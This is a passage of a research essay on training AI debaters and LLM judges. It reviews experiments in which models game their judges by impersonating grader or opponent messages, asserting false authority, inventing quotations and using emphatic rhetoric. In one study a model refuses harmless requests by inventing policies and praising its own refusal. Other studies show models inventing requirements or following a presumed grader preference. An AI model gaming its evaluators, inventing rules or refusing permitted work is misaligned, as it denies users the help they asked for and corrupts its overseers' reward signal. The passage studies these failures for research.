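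This is the strongest argument for deliberately discounting a cue, and it doesn't assume that judges are gullible. But the best weight in the model is always above zero, though it approaches zero as a cue becomes very easy to manipulate. In this example, ignoring detail altogether is as bad as trusting it naively, and penalising it is worse than either. Frankel and Kartik therefore support underweighting explanations but not counting them against a debater. When there are several cues, they recommend discounting the easily manipulated ones most, so the rest have relatively more influence.

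The argument depends on two conditions. First, the judge must be able to commit to how much it trusts detail. An AI judge with a fixed prompt can do this, but a human judge who notices that detail has become more reliable will be tempted to trust it more. Second, debaters must differ in how much they game the cue, because if they all padded equally, the judge could subtract the padding. When one model plays both sides, the padding may be nearly equal, although the model's readiness to pad could still vary from question to question.

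The advice reverses when the judge values gaming ability itself. In the example, if that ability makes up more than about 38% of what the judge wants to measure, the judge should give the cue more weight than the 0.68 adjustment would. This partly applies to a developer who wants debaters to explain things well. Discounting a cue also doesn't improve accuracy if the cue already separates the two sides, as education does in Spence's example. When there is little padding and most of it is in weaker cases, the best weight can exceed 1, because the padding narrows the visible gap between good and bad cases, so a given visible gap reflects a larger real one.

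### When a discounted speaker exaggerates

In Frankel and Kartik's model, people game a cue less when it counts for less. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found the opposite in an experiment with human advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accuracy, but they saw each jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and sent written suggestions. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two conditions.

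| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and final estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers inflated their own private estimates. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more, but this change could be due to chance and was too small to offset the additional $4.00 in the suggestions. Their individual final estimates were further from the truth than without disclosure. The average of those estimates was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, but only because people in this experiment tended to undervalue the jars.

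A follow-up with 261 people used house prices, which advisers estimated fairly accurately. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 when they shared the estimators' interests, $236,137 when they had a hidden conflict of interest, and $255,394 when the conflict was disclosed. This time estimators clearly discounted the advice.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate strategically to cancel the discount they expect, or may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. Only the first explanation applies to a debater trained purely on verdicts. Both may have contributed to the results, so the $7.10 probably overstates the effect of strategic exaggeration.

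The payments help explain why the experiment's results differ from Frankel and Kartik's model. An adviser's pay rose with the estimate until the estimate was just over $5 above the true value, and then stopped rising. Advisers who expected their advice to be discounted more had to suggest a higher value to earn the same pay, and exaggerating had no penalty except perhaps some guilt. In the model, each additional bit of gaming is harder than the last, so people game a signal less when it is given less weight. Debates resemble the coin-jar experiment in that a debater needs only enough persuasion to win. If debaters can use a cue without effort or penalty, discounting it may therefore lead them to use it more.

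How debaters adapt should depend on how much weight the judge gives to confidence after training. If the judge still favours confidence a little, the correction has not gone far enough, and a debater gains by exaggerating its confidence. If the judge counts confidence against an answer, the training has overcorrected, and a debater gains from feigned hedging. Neither tactic helps if the judge gives confidence no weight.

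Other disclosure experiments have given mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory studies where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The jar experiment also lacked a central feature of debate, someone to tell the estimators that the average suggestion under disclosure was about $6 too high.

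### What an opponent can expose

The main objection to the imitation argument is that a debater's opponent has every reason to expose a trick. If Bob's short answer hides a missing step, Alice can identify it. Exposure makes brevity riskier for Bob than for Alice, which is the difference Spence's condition requires.

Whether this works depends on how the judge treats accusations, because Bob can also accuse Alice of leaving something out. Suppose that a short answer adds 0.20 to a debater's chance of winning, that the opponent always alleges a missing step, and that the accusation lowers that chance by 0.50 if the judge upholds it.

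| Accurate accusations upheld | False accusations upheld | Cost to dishonest debater | Cost to honest debater | Who answers briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.05 | only the honest debater |
| 30% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.15 | both |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | neither |

In the last two rows, the judge cannot tell accurate accusations from false ones, so a debater can copy an accusation as easily as a hedge. Brevity carries no information whether the judge is trusting or severe, and larger penalties do not help such a judge.

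The judge therefore has to check the alleged gap against the answer and the evidence, and penalise the debater only if the conclusion needs the missing step. It cannot rely on disagreement alone. Wolitzky shows that a receiver with two advisers can sometimes keep both honest by threatening to take an action both dislike if their reports differ. This threat does not work in a zero-sum debate, because debaters with opposite answers always differ and any verdict that hurts one helps the other.

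Missing steps suit this kind of checking because the judge can see the omission once someone points it out. Feigned hedges are harder to expose. If Alice says that Bob is only pretending to be unsure, she is making a claim about his beliefs that the ledger can't settle. The judge can make the doubt checkable by requiring Bob to say exactly what he is unsure of and which record would resolve it. If he says he doubts that the two lines describe the same delivery, Alice can point to the matching delivery note number. If he can't name anything that would resolve his doubt, the judge should not count the hedge for or against him, since an honest debater may also be unable to explain its doubt.

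## How training finds what a judge will accept

A debater can learn feigned hedging without intending to deceive anyone. If it sometimes hedges and wins more often when it does, training that makes winning speeches more common will also make hedging more common. Recent experiments with AI judges show which weaknesses debaters learn to exploit first through such training, and what happens when developers fix one.

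### Scoring a group of responses

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's responses to the same prompt. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the prompt, often eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The judge scores each response.
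3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the words in responses with a positive advantage become slightly more likely, and the words in responses with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others −0.35. If the judge accepts six, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.54 and each rejected one −1.62. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

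As with the rewards in the DeepMind experiment, the update does not depend on why the judge accepted a response. It applies to every word in the response, so habits can spread just because they occur in accepted responses. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and rarer if they tended to accompany poor quality.

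A judge that gives tone no weight can still change how debaters sound. Suppose four of eight speeches are hedged, and the judge, considering only the arguments, accepts three plain speeches and one hedged one. Accepted speeches have an advantage of 0.94 and rejected ones −0.94, so the hedged speeches average −0.47 and training makes hedging less likely. Sadi and colleagues found that models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones. If that also holds among several answers to the same question, an accurate judge would gradually train debaters out of sincere hedging.

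### Exposure and the first loophole

A model cannot learn to exploit a weakness that none of its responses happen to touch. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined two quantities. One is propensity, the share of the model's responses that display a pattern. The other is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of cases in which it accepts the pattern although the response is wrong. Their product is the pattern's exposure:

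exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure multiplied by the number of responses in a training step gives the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should produce per step when training begins.

Lyu and colleagues tested the formula on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered maths problems with whole-number solutions. An AI judge decided whether each answer matched the correct one. Its verdict was the only reward, and a separate program recorded which answers were really right.

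None of the 14 response patterns studied includes a solution. Some consist only of punctuation, random characters or the opening words of a chain of reasoning. Others assert that the answer is correct, claim special expertise, or imitate a message from the grading system. Earlier researchers had found that AI judges sometimes accept such responses even when given the correct answer.

The untrained model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to pick up. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these amounts across three versions of the model so that every pattern appeared at every level. Before reinforcement learning, they recorded each pattern's exposure and measured its propensity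 and false-positive rate.

The main experiment had 36 training runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that kind and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. They also ran six smaller tests with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which pattern would come first.

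| Prediction based on | First exploited pattern named correctly, main runs | First exploited pattern named correctly, two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

In one of the two-pattern runs, training found false claims of authority before it found unsupported assertions that the answer could be proved. The false claims made up 2.13% of the model's responses, and the judge accepted 61% of them. With 256 responses per step, that is about 3.3 undeserved rewards per step. The unsupported assertions fooled the judge 90% of the time but made up only 0.59% of responses, for about 1.4 undeserved rewards per step.

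Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether the model will exploit a pattern at all. Across the 24 runs with the four core judges, a random exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a random unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. The false-positive rate is therefore informative about whether a pattern will be exploited, but it is a poor guide to what a particular model will learn first.

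The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was an even worse guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 93.3% accurate on them, and the model exploited it in one run out of three. Developers then trained that judge further, which raised its accuracy to 97.9%, but the model exploited the new version in all three runs with hard problems. The new version accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, up from 13% and 37% before the further training.

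Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation would begin. Lyu and colleagues' formula, fitted to their main runs, implies that a pattern earning two undeserved rewards per step takes off at about step 138, and one earning four at about step 67. No pattern that started below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step took off in the main runs. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula's central prediction.

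In six runs, including some of the additional tests, another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. Once most responses in a group display the same pattern, the average score is roughly that pattern's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often has a positive advantage. In one of the two-pattern runs, the more persuasive pattern could not take over because it had already disappeared from the model's responses.

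### Why exploitation needed hard problems

Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It appeared in 12 of the 21 runs that combined these problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times in eight.

The difference follows from how GRPO compares responses. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

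√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where many correct answers were also rewarded.

How often a trick fails also affects whether it spreads. If a pattern fools the judge 61% of the time, it beats the average in a group where the judge accepts 20% of responses, so training makes it more common. In a group where the judge accepts 65%, the same pattern falls slightly below average, and training makes it rarer. This explains how patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step failed to spread on easy problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

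A debater assigned the wrong side of a question may face similar conditions. Suppose a group contains eight speeches for the same wrong answer and only one wins. That speech gets an advantage of 2.47 regardless of what persuaded the judge. A strong judge makes such wins rare, but each one has a large effect on training.

### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues also simulated repairing a judge. They repeated four runs from the main experiment with an added rule that rejected every instance of one pattern, during both training and evaluation, and left the judge's other verdicts unchanged. The model exploited the judge in all four runs.

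In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the weakness that would have most alarmed a developer in an ordinary test of the judge. The model still exploited the pattern it had exploited in the original runs.

In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited first, and the model moved to a different one. It moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure with one judge, and to the one ranked third among those that remained with the second. The predicted pattern, imitation of a system message, did not spread with the second judge, which accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% of all responses it accepted from the model before training.

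Blocking the original winner delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Since the researchers evaluated the model every 10 steps, the shorter delay was the smallest they could have detected.

A warning in a judge's prompt would usually be less reliable than this rule, because the judge could still miss some instances of the trick. But the warning might also do more good, since it could make the judge suspicious of related tricks, which the rule could not. Four runs are too few to estimate how long a typical fix would last, but they show that blocking the most effective known trick may not change what the model learns first.

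The larger uncertainty is whether these results apply to rhetoric. They come from one small model, trained briefly on maths problems with patterns the researchers had planted, which replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. These patterns were also crude substitutes for an answer. A response that was just a punctuation mark was always wrong, whereas a hedged or confident speech may defend a right answer or a wrong one. A habit of hedging or sounding confident can therefore earn deserved rewards too, which exposure does not count.

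### A debater facing a distrustful judge

An invented example shows how distrust could change what a debater learns. Suppose a debater defending wrong answers uses confident jargon in 20% of its speeches and feigned hedging in 3%. Before the judge is trained to distrust rhetoric, it accepts 40% of the speeches with jargon and 30% of the hedged ones. After training, it accepts only 5% of the speeches with jargon, but it overcorrects and accepts 50% of the hedged ones.

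The last column of the table uses a second score from Lyu and colleagues that accounts for the group's average. The score is propensity times (*f* − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *f* is the pattern's false-positive rate and *q* is the judge's overall acceptance rate, here 20% for both judges. A positive score means that training initially makes the pattern more common. The pattern exploited first also ranked highest on this score in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs.

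| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | Wrongly accepted | Exposure | Score allowing for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | confident jargon | 20% | 40% | 0.080 | +0.100 |
| Unwarned | feigned hedging | 3% | 30% | 0.009 | +0.008 |
| Distrustful | confident jargon | 20% | 5% | 0.010 | −0.075 |
| Distrustful | feigned hedging | 3% | 50% | 0.015 | +0.023 |

With the unwarned judge, jargon earns nearly nine times as many undeserved rewards as hedging, so the debater should learn jargon first. With the distrustful judge, it should learn hedging first, even though it hedges much less often than it uses jargon. Total exposure is 0.025 with the distrustful judge and 0.089 with the unwarned one, so the distrustful judge makes fewer of these errors when training starts, but that advantage shrinks as the debater hedges more. If the debater hedged in every speech for a wrong answer and the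 acceptance rate stayed the same, the distrustful judge would accept half of those speeches.

Ranked by exposure alone, jargon would come first again if the judge accepted more than 7.5% of the speeches that used it, if the debater feigned hedging in fewer than 2% of its speeches, or if the judge accepted less than a third of the hedged speeches. Even then, jargon might not spread, because a pattern that wins 8% of the time is still well below the 20% average. On the second score, the judge would have to accept jargon about 25% of the time before it spread faster than hedging.

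Suppose instead that the judge does not overcorrect, so that distrust lowers its acceptance of jargon to 5% but leaves its acceptance of hedging at 30%. Jargon has slightly higher exposure than hedging (0.010 against 0.009), but it loses so often that training makes it rarer. Hedging still wins more often than average, so it slowly becomes more common.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Exposure measured at the start cannot reveal a strategy that the model develops only during training. This limitation matters more in longer runs, such as those in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Meta and Yale trained models for up to 1,200 steps on general requests such as essay questions, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its scores, which ranged from 0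 to 9, trained other models against those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Every model trained against one of these judges ended up reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters. The scores from the smaller judge rose to nearly the maximum, while those from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and giving a judge a marking guide that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request did not prevent it.

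Other judges learned to reason before judging by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Models trained against them also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but one of them, a Llama model, did so by refusing harmless requests. In all 100 examples that Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected, it invented a policy forbidding the request, marked the response as finished, and added an assessment praising its own refusal.

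The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing questions of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The two Qwen models the researchers trained did worse on the benchmark.

Part of this trick was to appear cautious and obedient to rules, which a judge watching for boastful rhetoric might trust. The scoring prompt already contained a rule against manipulative responses, because earlier models had produced them. Liu, Yu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it after several attempts. The experiment closely resembles training against a distrustful judge, though the warnings were about manipulating the score rather than about tone, and there was no opposing debater to point out that the policy was invented.

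Comparing two responses did not solve the problem. A further experiment rewarded each response for the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. The trained Llama model learned to invent requirements that its own response met and its rival's did not, and to add them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. Even after the benchmark corrected for style, the model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3.

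Testing the judges on existing answers would not have predicted these differences. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b scored the models trained against them very differently. Scores from the reasoning judges rose slowly until about training step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, so a shorter experiment could have missed the strategy.

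### Models that follow what they believe the grader wants

The mechanism described so far requires no knowledge of the judge. Some models also reason about what their grader will reward, which could lead a debater to use a rewarded style far more often from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning.

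They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

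An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from either set of documents, so the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style choices such as which quotation marks to use.

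These experiments did not involve debate, but they suggest how a debater could adapt quickly. A debater that learned from published documents that its judge distrusts confidence might start hedging before training had rewarded it for doing so. In the invented example, if its use of feigned hedging rose from 3% to 30%, exposure would rise from 0.015 to 0.150.

The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the tendency. The o3 result may therefore depend on how o3 was trained.

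The variety of the training may partly explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader rewards. These strategies earn reward on every kind of task rather than just one. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, greater variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

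Debate training would probably cover many subjects while giving the judge the same instructions throughout. A debater can use a hedged tone in any debate, whereas a false claim about a timber delivery helps in only one. If the judge rewards that tone on every subject, varied training should favour feigned hedging over subject-specific deceptions, even when no debater reasons about the judge.

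## What debaters learn when trained against a fixed judge

Critics trained to win debates have tended to become more emphatic. The fullest evidence comes from the DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, in which Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with and without a critic. The judge had not been trained to distrust rhetoric, but its prompt told it to "Ignore persuasive language".

### Mathematics problems with and without a critic

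Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it without hearing from Bob. In debate, the judge saw Bob's critique before voting. A third arrangement replaced the judge with an answer key to estimate how well the model could do with reliable rewards.

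| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.74, compared with 72.63 for the baseline and 77.30 for the answer key, so it closed about 45% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

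The two methods differed more after the peak. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without an answer key could not have known when to stop training the baseline, so debate's stability is a bigger advantage than the two-point difference suggests.

In the baseline, which did not include Bob, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that appeared to come from Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. Alice assumed that letter 9 had not yet arrived and would be typed first, which gives 128. The correct answer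 is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later in the afternoon. Her solution included a passage in which "Bob" found no flaws and another in which "Judge" called the logic good, and the real judge accepted the solution.

The baseline judge's prompt also included the instruction to ignore persuasive language, so the instruction did not prevent this. The judge also became less thorough as training went on. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

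Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate kept the judge more reliable. One likely reason is that Bob loses every vote Alice wins, so training rewards him for exposing her tricks. Late in training, Bob often pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, and the judge kept checking her solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model could therefore learn mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to gain reward.

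Slower training may also have helped. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore changed less at each step, which would delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. But slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two debaters against each other, both seemed to have mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through the run, yet accuracy held up until the end. A baseline with the same slow training would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

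The judge's performance was measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It falls when Alice fools the judge into accepting wrong solutions or Bob fools it into rejecting right ones. But the MCC depends on both the judge's discrimination and its threshold. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that rejects 70% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones has an MCC of 0.60. A judge that rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones has an MCC of 0.52, although d′ is 1.81 for both. A steady MCC is therefore good evidence that neither debater had badly exploited the judge, but the judge could still have become somewhat stricter.

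When the answer key determined the reward, the model earned much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when a judge determined the reward, and the difference between the two gaps grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. This fits the prediction that varied training favours tactics that work everywhere, such as a tone of voice.

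### Wrong answers with no rhetoric in them

Kenton and colleagues also state that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the gap between judge and model matters or only the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, without a critic, using eight judges in 12 model-judge pairings.

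Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at first and about half by the end, while the other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99%. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over the model trained against it was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what one would expect if that lead were decisive. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of a judge's initial ability from that of its lead over the model.

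The wrong answers that fooled these judges were often plainly written. One answered a problem in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Its steps were correct until it added the three numbers and got 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) similarly found that the wrong answers that fooled a judge became shorter on average after training. A judge that distrusted rhetoric would find none in such answers and would still have to check the arithmetic.

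In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of Alice's solutions side by side and rewarded only the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

### Limits on what the critic can write

Bob had the advantage in debate because he could read Alice's solution before writing his critique, while she had to prepare for any attack he might make. In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob won by writing at length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to Alice's first solution or to either player's private reasoning.

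The debaters' behaviour changed with the restrictions and with the strength of the judge.

| Judge | Protocol | What the debaters learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No critic | Alice impersonated the judge and Bob, and used authoritative language | Peaked, then fell |
| Standard | Critique of any length | Bob wrote at length and won almost every time | Collapsed |
| Standard | Critique with a word limit | Bob pointed to skipped steps, but also quibbled over wording | Held near its peak |
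| Standard | Critique of up to 150 words | Bob added bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated | Stayed stable |
| Weakened | Critique with a word limit | Bob bluffed, invented quotations and used capitals | Better than with no critic |
| Weakened | Critique and rebuttal with word limits | Alice answered with capitals and accusations of her own | Nearly matched the standard judge with a critique |

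Bob's quibbles included asking whether the numbers in a problem were meant to be real or complex. These won him an occasional vote but rarely a majority. He also demanded that the judge reject solutions for what he called catastrophic and irrefutable flaws. Bob did all this even though the prompt told the judge to ignore persuasive language. The instruction may have made such tactics less effective, but every run included it, so its effect is unknown.

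Instructions to the debaters had little lasting effect. One prompt called Bob an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, Bob often conceded when he had found no error, but by the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under both prompts. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned to ignore that instruction too, because solving the problem won more votes.

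A word limit restricts length directly, so the judge does not need to estimate how much length has swayed it and cannot over- or undercorrect. A critic also can't evade the limit by sounding more modest. But the limit leaves other cues available, such as bold type and capitals, which fit easily into 150 words.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a similar shift outside debate, in a small model trained to argue about moral questions before an automated judge. The judge favoured longer answers, and a length penalty removed almost all of that advantage. The model still learned a more prescriptive style, which made it more decisive without improving its judgment.

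A drawback of word limits is that they also apply to honest critics. Some errors can be explained briefly. In one debate, Alice looked for the minimum of an expression and assumed that a certain quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob explained in about 70 words that the equation had one real root at that value instead of the three the problem required. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the solution. An error that shows up only after working through several cases might take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues warn that limits can stop the critic from explaining subtle errors clearly, even when a longer explanation would help the judge.

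This is the same kind of loss as when debaters learn to be brief because the judge rewards brevity, but the developer can control it by setting the limit and raising it for harder problems. A judge who prefers short answers keeps rewarding further cuts.

Restricting how Alice presented her solutions did not work. In runs without a critic, the researchers asked her to use numbered steps, each with a maximum length, to make errors easier to find. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, possibly because the format took effort away from the mathematics. Limits on presentation are therefore not generally safe, and the ones that worked applied to the critic.

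Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, so it could check less. Bob then invented direct quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Adding a rebuttal improved both the judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy, probably because the judge has the solution in front of it, which makes a false quotation easy to expose. Alice's rebuttals were still full of capital letters and accusations, which Kenton and colleagues say was not what they had hoped for.

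They are less worried by Bob's conduct than one might expect, because only Alice's first solution would be used after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts. His rhetoric matters only if it leads to the wrong reward for Alice. By that standard, the emphatic critiques at 150 words were tolerable, but the long ones in the preliminary runs were not.

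### A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth

Kenton and colleagues also kept Alice fixed and tried two ways of rewarding Bob using the answer key, instead of rewarding him for every vote against her. In one version, Bob said whether her solution was right and earned reward when he was correct. In the other, he earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong.

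Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so he could recognise many errors. He learned to convince the judge much more slowly. Kenton and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn much from, or that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first assessment.

More distrust could make this worse, though no experiment has tested it. A debater learns from differences in reward, and a judge that gives little weight to anything Bob writes produces small differences. Suppose a good critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 50% to 60%. The average of eight votes varies by about 18 percentage points from chance alone, so a 10-point gain is hard to detect. If the same critique raises a more suspicious judge's chance of voting correctly from 50% to only 55%, training needs about four times as many comparisons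 to detect the difference equally well.

How a warning affects Bob's learning depends on what it makes the judge distrust. If the judge responds less to Bob's tone but just as much to his evidence, the votes become less noisy and Bob should learn faster. If the judge doubts Bob himself, Bob learns more slowly.

The judge's prompt in the main debate experiment included a warning of that second kind, to assess Bob's critique critically because he had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. This was sensible advice about an adversarial critic. If the judge received the same prompt in the truth experiment, it would have encouraged undeserved suspicion of Bob, who no longer gained anything by attacking a correct solution.

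### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems using a weaker judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

The critic called solutions inadequate in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. When it had two turns, it learned to say in the first that the solution appeared correct and to attack it in the second, after the solver had used its only rebuttal. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected a growing number of correct solutions. A judge can therefore become too strict without being warned against rhetoric, because a trained critic has learned what makes it reject answers.

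The solver improved even though the judge got worse. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, whose work is described below, explain that a judge can improve a solver as long as its verdicts remain informative on average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the solver's correct work, but training still favours right answers because they earn twice as much reward on average as wrong ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the solver would learn nothing.

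Kenton and colleagues list several differences between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). In the DeepMind experiment, both the solver and the critic still had a lot to learn. It also used harder problems and more capable models, and training adjusted all of the model's parameters.

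These differences may explain why one critic protected the judge and the other misled it, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered. The DeepMind critic also dominated when it could write at length, so the strict word limit may have mattered as much as any of the listed differences. The results of Wells and colleagues come from a single run of each arrangement.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many speeches

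Training debaters takes a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute that takes less, called best-of-*n* selection. A model writes many responses, and the researchers draw *n* of them at random and keep the one the judge rates highest. This favours responses that persuade the judge but leaves the model unchanged.

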